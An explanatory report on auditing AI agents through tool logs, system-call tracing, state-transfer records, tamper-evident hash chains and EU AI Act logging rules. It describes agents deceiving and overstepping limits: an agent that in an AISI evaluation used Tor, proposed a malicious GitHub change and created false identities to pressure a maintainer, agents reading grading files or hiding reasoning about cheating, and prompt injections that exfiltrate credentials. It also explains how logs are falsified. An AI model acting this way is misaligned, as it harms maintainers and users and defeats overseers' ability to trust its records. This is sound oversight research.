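The folder contains 840 files, and 12 of them include the word "OVERDUE". When the agent runs the script, the harness records one call:

```
call_8Rk9  run_command  arguments  "python3 total_overdue.py"
                        result     "18412.50"
```

The script read all 840 files and sent the full text of 12 invoices to an outside currency converter, which needed only the amounts. The agent wrote the script with an earlier tool call, so a complete log also contains the code. A careful reader could tell from the code that invoices went to a converter, but not how many were sent. The reader also couldn't tell which company received them, because the script took the address from the machine's settings. If the script had come with a package that the agent installed, the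 log might not contain the code. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives a more harmful example, in which a helper script reads a user's private login keys and uploads them. The agent's record contains one command and none of the files or addresses.

Such calls are common. *TraceLab* (2026) found that running commands was the most frequent tool call for both Claude and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In three configurations that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) examined, file reads were the most frequent, at 30–42% of calls, but shell commands made up 23–30%. A single run can also start many programs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a median of 724.5 subprocesses (programs started by other programs) for SWE-agent, another coding agent.

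An agent can make fewer tool calls without doing less work. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared agents that had only specialised tools with agents that had only a shell. On one of its two benchmarks, the median number of calls per task was 13.0 with the specialised tools and 7.5 with the shell. A likely reason is that one shell command can bundle repeated operations that would otherwise be separate calls.

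### What the operating system can add

A program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Software that records the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts would therefore capture the 840 file reads and the 12 uploads in Ana's case, however the agent wrote the script. On Linux, developers often record system calls with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs.

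It is harder to connect the events with the agent's task. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, do this by also recording the traffic between the agent and its model. Their software reads this traffic inside the encryption library, where the text is still legible, so nobody has to modify the harness. It then links system events to a model response using three clues:

- The program that caused the event descends from the agent's own process.
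- The event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response.
- The same file name, address or command appears in both.

For Ana's script, the first clue would link all 840 file reads to the agent. The other two would miss most of them, because the script could run longer than half a second and the model's response did not list the files.

In one test of AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it read a system file listing user accounts and send the file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model then flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. One demonstration doesn't show how many attacks the system would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

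The clue about descent fails when information passes through a file to an unrelated program. For example, Ana's agent might save a list of suppliers that a backup program copies an hour later. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by marking every ordinary file that the agent's processes write to, and then every program that reads a marked file. In the paper's test, a script started by the agent wrote and renamed a file, which an independent program later read. An ordinary application trace did not connect that program to the agent, but Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 runs of each of four configurations.

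Cui and colleagues planned this chain in advance, so the test doesn't measure how many false links the method would create on a busy machine. There could be many, because once the backup program has read one marked file, the software marks everything the program writes afterwards. The method also misses some ways of reading files, such as memory mapping, and the marks are lost after a restart.

Bühler and colleagues used system-level records to check whether agents that got the right answer had also behaved well. They gave Codex 77 tasks with three models and ran each task three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. A test that checks only the final answer would miss both. Their security rules, which they tested separately, detected four of five categories of attack and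 raised no false alarms in 50 runs, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%.

All three studies measured how much the recording slowed the work down:

| Study | Work | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Exploring a code repository | 3.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Writing code | 4.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Compiling a repository | 0.4% |
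| Cui and colleagues | Rapid cycles of starting programs and handling files, on a 16-core AMD processor | 0.2–1.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | The same cycles on a smaller ARM processor | 3.5% |
| Bühler and colleagues | Benchmark tasks | No significant difference |

Zheng and colleagues describe their overhead as less than 3%, but that is the average (2.9%), and some tasks exceeded it. They ran each task only three times with and without monitoring. The differences ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 seconds, which ordinary variation in the model's response time could explain. Still, all three studies suggest that the slowdown is not a strong reason to avoid this kind of recording. The time people need to interpret the records is probably a bigger drawback.

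Operating-system records also have gaps. They cover only the machines on which the company installs the software, so they can't show what the currency converter did with the invoices. If the agent works in a web browser, many different clicks may look like similar encrypted traffic from one program. The records also don't show why the agent took an action, so twelve uploads to a currency converter look much like twelve uploads to a thief unless someone knows who owns the address.

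### The UK AI Security Institute case

In the summer of 2026, network traffic led investigators to agent behaviour that nobody had noticed in the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the hacking abilities of seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

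According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring detected on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It had also created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

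AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

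The agent's transcripts contained enough information to identify these actions, but the case shows that a record can exist for days before anyone reads the important part. Staff learned from the Tor traffic which system to examine, though the traffic alone could not have revealed the false identities.

The alert also depended partly on luck. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An ordinary connection to GitHub might have gone unnoticed, because AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general monitoring and is now introducing monitors that follow an evaluation as it runs and can block actions.

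One agent also left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. An investigator with a complete log of a later agent's calls would still need the log of the earlier run to learn where the accounts came from.

### Changes between tool calls

The agent's software can also move or lose information without a tool call. Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Don't write to Norbury Paper, I'm going to phone them." After a long series of invoices, compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary that omits this instruction. The agent then emails Norbury. The tool log correctly records the email, and the full transcript still contains Ana's instruction. An investigator who has only these two records might conclude that the agent ignored her, when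 the instruction was no longer in its context.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and storing them outside the summary preserved most of them. They also cite a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as writing summaries on a set of programming tasks, and cost less.

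An agent's memory can affect what it does long after the original task. Many agents store notes for later sessions, and some harnesses write or merge these notes automatically. An agent might store the sentence "Suppliers may be told their payment date once finance has approved it" and later shorten it to "Suppliers may be told their payment date." Shah and Kathrotia call this loss of a source's restrictions "authority collapse". In a test they cite, it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In another study, a web agent saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later followed them on other websites.

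Restrictions can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. The accounts agent might tell the mail agent to contact all four suppliers but leave out the restriction about Norbury. Some harnesses hand off work through a tool, in which case a complete tool log contains the message. An investigator would still have to compare that message with everything the first agent knew to see what the message left out.

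Shah and Kathrotia call these movements of information "state transfers". They define eight types and propose that the harness write a record for each one. The table covers the five that an ordinary tool log is most likely to miss:

| Transfer | What could go wrong in Ana's case | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The summary drops her instruction about Norbury | The constraints and identifiers that survived; a link to the full transcript |
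| Memory write | The agent saves a false claim about a supplier's bank account | The source of the claim, how far to trust it, and any check |
| Merging of memories | The merged note drops the need for approval | The original notes, their authority and any that are no longer valid |
| Hand-off to another agent | The mail agent doesn't receive the exception | The task, data and permissions passed on; the result returned |
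| Rollback to an earlier state | The harness restores the files, but the email has already gone | The restored versions, the state of the model server, and effects that remain |

Ordinary code can do many of the checks, such as testing whether an invoice number is still in the summary or whether the second agent received more permissions than the first had. Checking whether a paraphrase preserves Ana's instruction requires a model, which adds cost and can make mistakes.

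To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia built 120 normal runs and 120 runs with a deliberate fault. There were six families of faults, including dropped constraints, forged source labels and approvals that the agent reused after a rollback. They then compared what an auditor could find with different records:

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
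| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans led to so many false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so the auditing software flagged actions that a user had allowed. The most valuable part of Shah and Kathrotia's own records was the links between each piece of information and its source. When they removed these links, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

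This is good evidence that tool logs miss faults of this kind, but 98.3% is probably far higher than the design would achieve in ordinary use, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves and placed them at the transfers that their software records. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing with live models in production. The overhead is less doubtful. The checks by ordinary code had median times between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, and records averaged 524 bytes.

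### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a full record of the run, someone has to find the step that caused the problem. *Who&When*, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether software can use logs from failed multi-agent runs to name the agent and the step responsible. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the first three methods found the step in only 14.2% of cases.

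*TRAIL*, also from 2025, tests whether models can locate the same errors that people marked in a set of traces. Shah and Kathrotia report that models able to take in very long texts also did poorly, so giving a model the entire trace does not solve the problem.

Newer methods first work out which events depended on which others. *DeFA* (2026) starts from the failure and traces these dependencies backwards. It was the most accurate of the methods its developers compared on Who&When, for both the agent and the step. Shah and Kathrotia, who report this ranking, give no percentage, so we can't tell from their account how much the result has improved on 14.2%. Their own 98.3% is not comparable because they used simpler, artificial faults and much richer records.

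People sometimes can't agree on the right answer either. Suppose a planted instruction reaches Ana's agent through the wording file, compaction removes her order to write only to suppliers, and the harness then sends an email to an outsider without asking her. Stopping any one of these steps might have prevented the leak, so a benchmark that accepts only one of them would mark other reasonable answers as wrong.

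Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of code repairs that passed their functional tests but left a security flaw. The flaw rarely originated in the step where the agent edited the code. Judges agreed more often on the type of mistake than on the exact step where it occurred, and they agreed least when the trace contained only the final file. Keeping intermediate versions of files would therefore help even a human investigator.

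### Asking about one part of an action

Investigators usually ask narrower questions than "What caused this?" For Ana's email, they might ask where the recipient's address came from, or which rule allowed the agent to send the email without her approval. Both questions concern the same call, but the answer to the first might be the database query and the answer to the second an instruction from the agent's developer.

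In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a method that takes the question into account. They also assembled 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs, in four groups: the rule behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of a failure, and the source of unsafe behaviour. Each question has one step marked as the source, and some also have further steps marked as carrying the information forward.

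Their method uses small open-weight models, so it works even if the company has no access to the inner workings of the agent's model. For the question about the address, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The small model receives the history of the run and a choice between the real action and an alternative, such as going ahead without that address.
2. The software measures how strongly each token in the history affects the small model's preference for the real action. This is the token's sensitivity, *a*.
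3. It also measures how similar the token is in meaning to the question. This is its relevance, *R*.
4. It combines the two into a score for each step in the history:

```
score of a step = (1 / √n) × sum of [ a × exp(R / τ) ] over its n tokens
```

A smaller value of the constant τ gives more weight to relevance to the question. Dividing by √n keeps long steps from ranking highest only because they contain more tokens.

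Three small models each rank the steps this way. If all three put the same step first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, another language model picks from the steps that at least one small model ranked in its top three.

The system found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, against 60.4% for the best frontier model that Liu and colleagues tested. The improvement is modest, and more than a third of the answers are still wrong. The rankings may be more useful than the single answer, because each of the three small models ranked the correct step in its top five for 81–87% of questions. An investigator could start with those five steps instead of reading the whole run.

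Liu and colleagues say they trace an action to the visible history, not to the computation inside the agent's model. The sensitivity scores come from other models, which may react differently to the same text. The result is therefore a good guide to where an investigator should look, but it can't prove that the chosen step caused the action.

### Why stored reasoning isn't proof

Many models produce reasoning text before they act, which can explain actions that look the same in other records. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent that already had the correct data uploaded it without permission to a public text-sharing site. In a network log alone, the upload could look like theft. According to the disclosure, the agent did it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

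Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents revealed in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. An investigator can use such a passage to decide where to look in the other records and what to check there.

But the text is the model's own account of what it is doing, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Ana's agent might write that it is sending the invoices because "the supplier needs a copy", when the planted instruction caused it to send them. Training can also make the text less informative. In research that Ezell and colleagues describe, penalising models for reasoning about cheating led some of them to hide the behaviour. The lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Bühler and colleagues point out that some providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, so the company may not be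 able to read it.

AISI reports that the agent considered adopting a new identity after someone challenged its code, which suggests that the investigators could read at least some of its reasoning. Yet they still can't say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

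Some causes lie outside the run. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause this. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to the company. No log of one conversation could have revealed it, because it lay in the model's training.

### Why a re-run may not repeat the action

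An investigator can test an explanation by removing the planted instruction and running the agent again. If the agent no longer leaks the invoices, that suggests the instruction was responsible. But a single re-run is weak evidence, because a model's output is usually partly random and the agent may act differently each time.

In the AISI case, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%. If that were the chance in every new run, there would be a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions in five re-runs. The chance may have varied between runs, because some agents found accounts and instructions that other agents had left on GitHub, and some had faulty task instructions.

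Repeating the test many times gives a better answer. Suppose the investigator runs Ana's task 20 times with the planted instruction and 20 times without it, and the agent leaks the invoices in six of the first group and none of the second. If the instruction made no difference, all six leaks would fall in the first group only about 1% of the time. The investigator could then be somewhat confident that the instruction makes leaks more likely. This would not prove that it caused the original leak, because the agent might occasionally leak invoices for another reason.

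The conditions also have to match those of the original run. The invoices and the wording file may have changed since, and the provider may have replaced the model or restricted access to it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigator shouldn't let the agent send real emails again. The harness can return the stored results instead, but it has none for calls the agent didn't make the first time.

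Even resending an identical conversation may not reproduce an agent's decision. To save time, a model server can keep a KV cache of intermediate calculations from text it has already processed. If the harness cancels part of a conversation but the server keeps the calculations for that part, the cancelled text can still affect the next decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which this changed 25 of 63 decisions, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session open after a cancellation, so it may not affect most agents. Where it does, an investigator who sends the same text to a fresh server would unknowingly be testing different conditions.

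Saving the state of a run at several points makes re-runs more useful. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system for diagnosing computer faults that logs each of its four stages, so operators can identify the stage that failed, correct it and continue from there. For Ana's task, the company could save the agent's context and a copy of the relevant data just before each email. An investigator could then repeat the agent's decision about a single email many times without recreating the earlier steps.

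## Can the log itself be trusted?

All of this work relies on a log that can be wrong. A bug in the harness can drop a call, and an administrator can delete an embarrassing entry months later. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found falsified tool-call entries in some transcripts. If the supplier sued over Ana's email, it would have to rely on a log that belongs to the other side.

Trust in a log involves four separate properties, and no single mechanism provides them all:

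| Property | For the entry about Ana's email | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It was true when written | The email really went to the four addresses in the entry | A record of the same email by another program |
| Nobody has altered it since | The addresses are the original ones | A hash chain with an outside witness; append-only storage |
| Nothing is missing | The agent didn't send a second email | An outside witness, for entries that someone deleted; a log from another program, for calls that the harness never recorded |
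| Its author is known | The harness wrote the entry, not someone with access to the log file | A signature |

### A hash chain for Ana's three calls

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The harness's log of Ana's task could look like this:

```
1  09:14:02  query_database  12 invoices       prev=0000  hash=a41c
2  09:14:07  read_file       late-payment.txt  prev=a41c  hash=5e90
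3  09:14:39  send_email      4 recipients      prev=5e90  hash=c27b

a41c = hash(entry 1, 0000)
5e90 = hash(entry 2, a41c)
c27b = hash(entry 3, 5e90)
```

These hashes are invented and shortened. SHA-256, the usual function, produces 64 characters.

Suppose the wording file contained a planted instruction, and an administrator wants to hide that the agent read it. He changes the file name in entry 2 to `holidays.txt`. Recomputing that entry's hash now gives a different value, such as 1d3f. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, 5e90, and the mismatch breaks the chain.

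However, computing a hash requires no password or key, so the administrator can repair the chain. He deletes entry 2, puts a41c into the email's entry and recomputes its hash:

```
1  09:14:02  query_database  12 invoices       prev=0000  hash=a41c
2  09:14:39  send_email      4 recipients      prev=a41c  hash=f06d
```

Every hash in this version is correct. Someone who receives only this file can't tell that there were ever three calls.

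The last entry is the easiest to change without detection, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry. In Ana's log, the last entry is the email that the supplier complained about.

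### What an outside witness adds

A witness is a party outside the company's control that regularly stores two values: the number of entries and the latest hash. After Ana's third call, it would store this:

```
09:15:00  count=3  latest=c27b
```

If the administrator later produces the log with two entries, neither the count nor the last hash matches. He could add a harmless invented entry to bring the count back to three, but the last hash would still be wrong. He would need a different log that ends in the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct one with SHA-256.

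*halo-record*, an open-source package for recording agents' actions, works this way. Its witness receives only the count and the latest hash, so the company doesn't have to show anyone its invoices. According to the project's page, an operator without a witness can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain".

According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, hopes to fund it with a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in this argument. But a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues supports it. They made ten internally consistent alternative versions of a log, each branching off at a different position. The hash chain detected none of them, but comparison with hashes the researchers had published on a blockchain exposed all ten.

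Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust, though they didn't test the alternatives. Ana's employer and a regular supplier could name an auditor in their contract instead.

Even with a good witness, someone can still change entries that the harness wrote after the witness last stored a hash. If an agent makes one call a second and the witness stores a hash every 100 entries, up to 100 seconds of entries are exposed. The witness also has no copy of the entries, so it can show that a log has changed but not what the log used to contain.

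The most serious gap is calls that the harness never recorded. If the agent sent a second email and the harness didn't log it, the count is still three and the witness will confirm that number. The halo-record page calls the result of its witness check a "completeness verdict", which is too strong because the check can't detect calls missing in this way.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger cryptography can't close this gap. In Ana's case, the proof rests on two possibilities: the agent sent one email that morning, or it sent two and the harness recorded only the first. The log, its signatures and the witness's two values are identical in both cases, so no check that uses only these can determine which happened.

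### Why the recorder's position matters

A recorder that runs inside the agent's own process stops if the process crashes, and an agent that can change its own software may be able to change the recorder too. A recorder at a gateway or in the database keeps working in both cases.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness called aider write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the entries were already false when the chain sealed them. A ledger the researchers kept outside the harness exposed the false records in every run.

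Harnesses can also omit tool calls from the log when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, for example, accepts only one tool call per response. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the response and saved neither the response nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records from 19 of 28 runs with one of the models tested lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those calls never ran, but an investigator would still want to know about them.

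Reading a log carefully for signs of tampering is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and showed the originals and the altered copies separately to models and human readers. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals as altered. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

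Records that an outsider can check seem to be rare. In an audit of 16 agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none that kept a record outsiders could verify without trusting the framework. A language model did the audit, but a model from another company also found none.

halo-record normally runs inside the agent, so it has the same weakness. It can also import entries from gateway logs, and it labels every entry with its source. A reader can therefore see which entries came from the agent's own process.

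### Signatures and the Agent Audit Trail draft

A hash shows that a text hasn't changed, but anyone can compute one. To sign an entry, a program needs a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the harness had signed Ana's entries, an administrator without the private key couldn't have repaired the chain after deleting the second entry.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format that combines hash chains with optional signatures. Its chain follows this formula:

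```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS puts the record into a standard form, so two programs get the same hash even if they list the fields in different orders. SHA-256 computes the hash, and `hex` writes it as text. If the previous record has a signature, the hash covers the signature too.

The administrator could still delete the email's entry from the end of the log, leaving two correctly signed entries. Sharif therefore recommends a closing record for each session, containing the number of entries and a session hash computed from all the earlier hashes. If the closing record is missing, either someone has cut the log short or the agent crashed. The draft also recommends storing the session hash in a separate append-only system, since someone with the signing key could write a new closing record.

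For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email. A second record then gives the outcome. If the harness crashed while sending Ana's email, the first record would remain, and an investigator would know to ask the mail company whether the email had gone out.

Sharif's draft lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, but recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway with its own key, for all other agents. The draft's reason is that such a recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is true of the gateway's software, but the company that runs it may have one. If Ana's employer controls the gateway, it protects the log from the agent but does little to protect it from the employer.

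The format is far from an accepted standard. It is an individual's draft, and a competing proposal, IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), lists six others for signed or chained agent records.

Signatures also support non-repudiation, meaning the signer can't credibly deny having written the entry. Ana's employer would find it hard to deny that its gateway recorded the email, but Ana could still deny asking for the email, because the signing key belongs to the gateway.

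NIST is still collecting ideas on how to make logs trustworthy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the NCCoE concept paper, sets out a possible project. NIST (2026) lists auditing and non-repudiation among the subjects on which it wants comments. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, one question is how organisations can make agents log "actions and intent in tamper-proof, verifiable ways". Hash chains and signatures reveal changes to a log but don't prevent them, so they don't make it tamper-proof. They also can't ensure that an agent's statement of its intent is true.

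### Append-only storage

Some storage systems prevent a file from being changed or deleted for a fixed period. Unlike a witness, they preserve the log entries themselves, so an investigator could still read about Ana's second call.

Append-only storage protects a log only to the extent that it is kept separate from people with a motive to change the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that users have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log. The operator could, for instance, fill a new store with a cleaned-up log and present that instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that numbers and chains its log entries, concludes that only a hash stored elsewhere can expose a rewrite of the whole log.

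Sharif suggests two log stores. The agent's operator runs a searchable one for everyday use, and a compliance team or an outside auditor runs an append-only one. Software compares the two every hour or every day. The outside auditor would be the better choice for a lawsuit, since the compliance team works for the same employer as Ana.

### Comparing the harness with the database

Only a second source can reveal calls that the harness never recorded. Here the harness has recorded one query, and its hash chain is intact:

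```
HARNESS    09:14:02.871  SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date ...
DATABASE   09:14:02.951  SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date ...
DATABASE   09:14:11.402  SELECT name, salary FROM payroll
```

The investigator should compare the logs in both directions:

| Difference | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only the database has the query | The harness left it out; the agent used another route; someone else used the account |
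| Only the harness has the query | The harness invented it; the query failed on the way; the database lost its entry |
| Both have it, with different text | The tool server added a row limit; someone altered one of the entries |

When two logs differ, an investigator knows where to look but often can't tell which log is wrong. Zhao gives an invented example in which a correctly signed agent log shows three emails and a mail gateway's log shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unrecorded route, the agent's log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record, such as the ID of the program that sent the email, settles it.

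A general claim is much easier to refute than to support. If Ana's company says that a person approves every email to a supplier, one email with no entry in the approval log refutes the claim, provided the log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every email in the period with an approval and show that no email could have gone out unrecorded.

Dai and colleagues tested software that automatically compared records against their outside ledger, which recorded the harness's traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. They set the comparison rules before collecting the records. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it reported the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

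In an earlier test, the software found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. These false alarms fell to one after the researchers added more legitimate differences to their list of exceptions. A company that compares its own logs can expect to make similar adjustments, such as adding an exception for the tool server's row limit. The tests covered only coding agents on tasks of up to seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to an accounts agent.

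The second log should be recorded as close as possible to where the call takes effect. In another experiment, the harness reported failed software tests as passed, both in its own record and to the model, so the record of model traffic contained the same false results. The test program's exit code, which the operating system reports when a program ends, revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For Ana's email, the best second log is therefore the mail service's, not the model provider's.

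Two logs aren't independent if the same administrator can edit both. Dai and colleagues checked their own ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly. A company could check its own log the same way if its provider keeps copies.

Comparing logs cannot reveal an action that bypassed all of them, such as an email the agent sent through a public webmail site from an unmonitored machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software is running. They haven't built this, and they expect it to make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible.

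### What these protections cost

Apart from outside timestamps, the measured delays are small next to the 141 milliseconds that Ana's query took:

| Source | Protection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Structured entries, hash chain and batching | 0.05 milliseconds per entry, against 0.02 for a plain log |
| AuditWeave | Hash chain | About 0.02 milliseconds per entry |
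| Sharif | Hash chain and signature | About 2 milliseconds per entry |
| Sharif | Timestamp from an outside authority | 50–200 milliseconds per request |

*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its recording is 93 times slower than adding items to a list in memory, but still handles about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. Sharif's figures come with no description of the test. An outside timestamp could take longer than the query itself, so the draft recommends requesting timestamps in batches.

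The cost of using a blockchain as the witness varies widely by network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that storing one hash for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both estimates depend on fees that change constantly.

An independent log takes up extra space. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

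## How much may be recorded, and how long must it be kept?

Append-only storage stops Ana's employer from altering its log, but also from deleting data it should no longer hold. Even in an ordinary log, the fields most useful to an investigator are also the most harmful if someone steals or misuses the log. Arguments and results can contain bank details, passwords and medical information, and the user field makes the log a record of Ana's working day.

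In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise reports about a software project. A hidden instruction in one report causes the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outsider and delete the project's history. The logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate. Logging the payloads would have revealed the theft, but it would also have put a copy of the credentials in the log.

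### The record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and some AI in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I. An agent that emails suppliers about overdue invoices is probably not high-risk, so Ana's employer would have none of the duties below. It would have them if it used an agent to sort job applications.

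Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the three main provisions:

| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
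| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system, must do the same |

The retention period also has to suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. The Act allows EU or national law, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so a regulator may be able to learn how an agent was designed long after the record of its actions is gone.

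Article 12 requires a system to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. It doesn't mention tool calls, arguments or results. A company probably couldn't meet this requirement for an agent that sorts job applications without recording most of its tool calls, but it could argue that recording only tool names and error codes was enough.

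The Act doesn't generally require the log to name the user either. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They may still not name the person who requested the search.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the provider hosts the agent, the deployer may have no logs to keep. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, and the provider could use that agreement to get access to the logs of another company's tool server. The requirement doesn't cover tools made publicly available under a free and open-source licence, but a company that runs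 such a tool itself can keep its own logs.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has the duties applying from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those in products under Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, 16 months earlier.

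The Omnibus didn't change the logging duties themselves. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27, among others, but not Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Some agents may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the transitional rules in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally covers high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies update agents often, so they will have to decide whether a new model or a new set of tools is a significant change.

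The Act also excludes testing and development before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The logging duties would therefore probably not have covered most of those agents, even if the duties had already applied and the test had counted as a high-risk use.

### The unfinished logging standard

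A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18229-1 is meant to be that standard for logging. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft that national standards bodies can still comment on. Its table of contents lists clauses on choosing events to log, storage and retention, and log protection and privacy.

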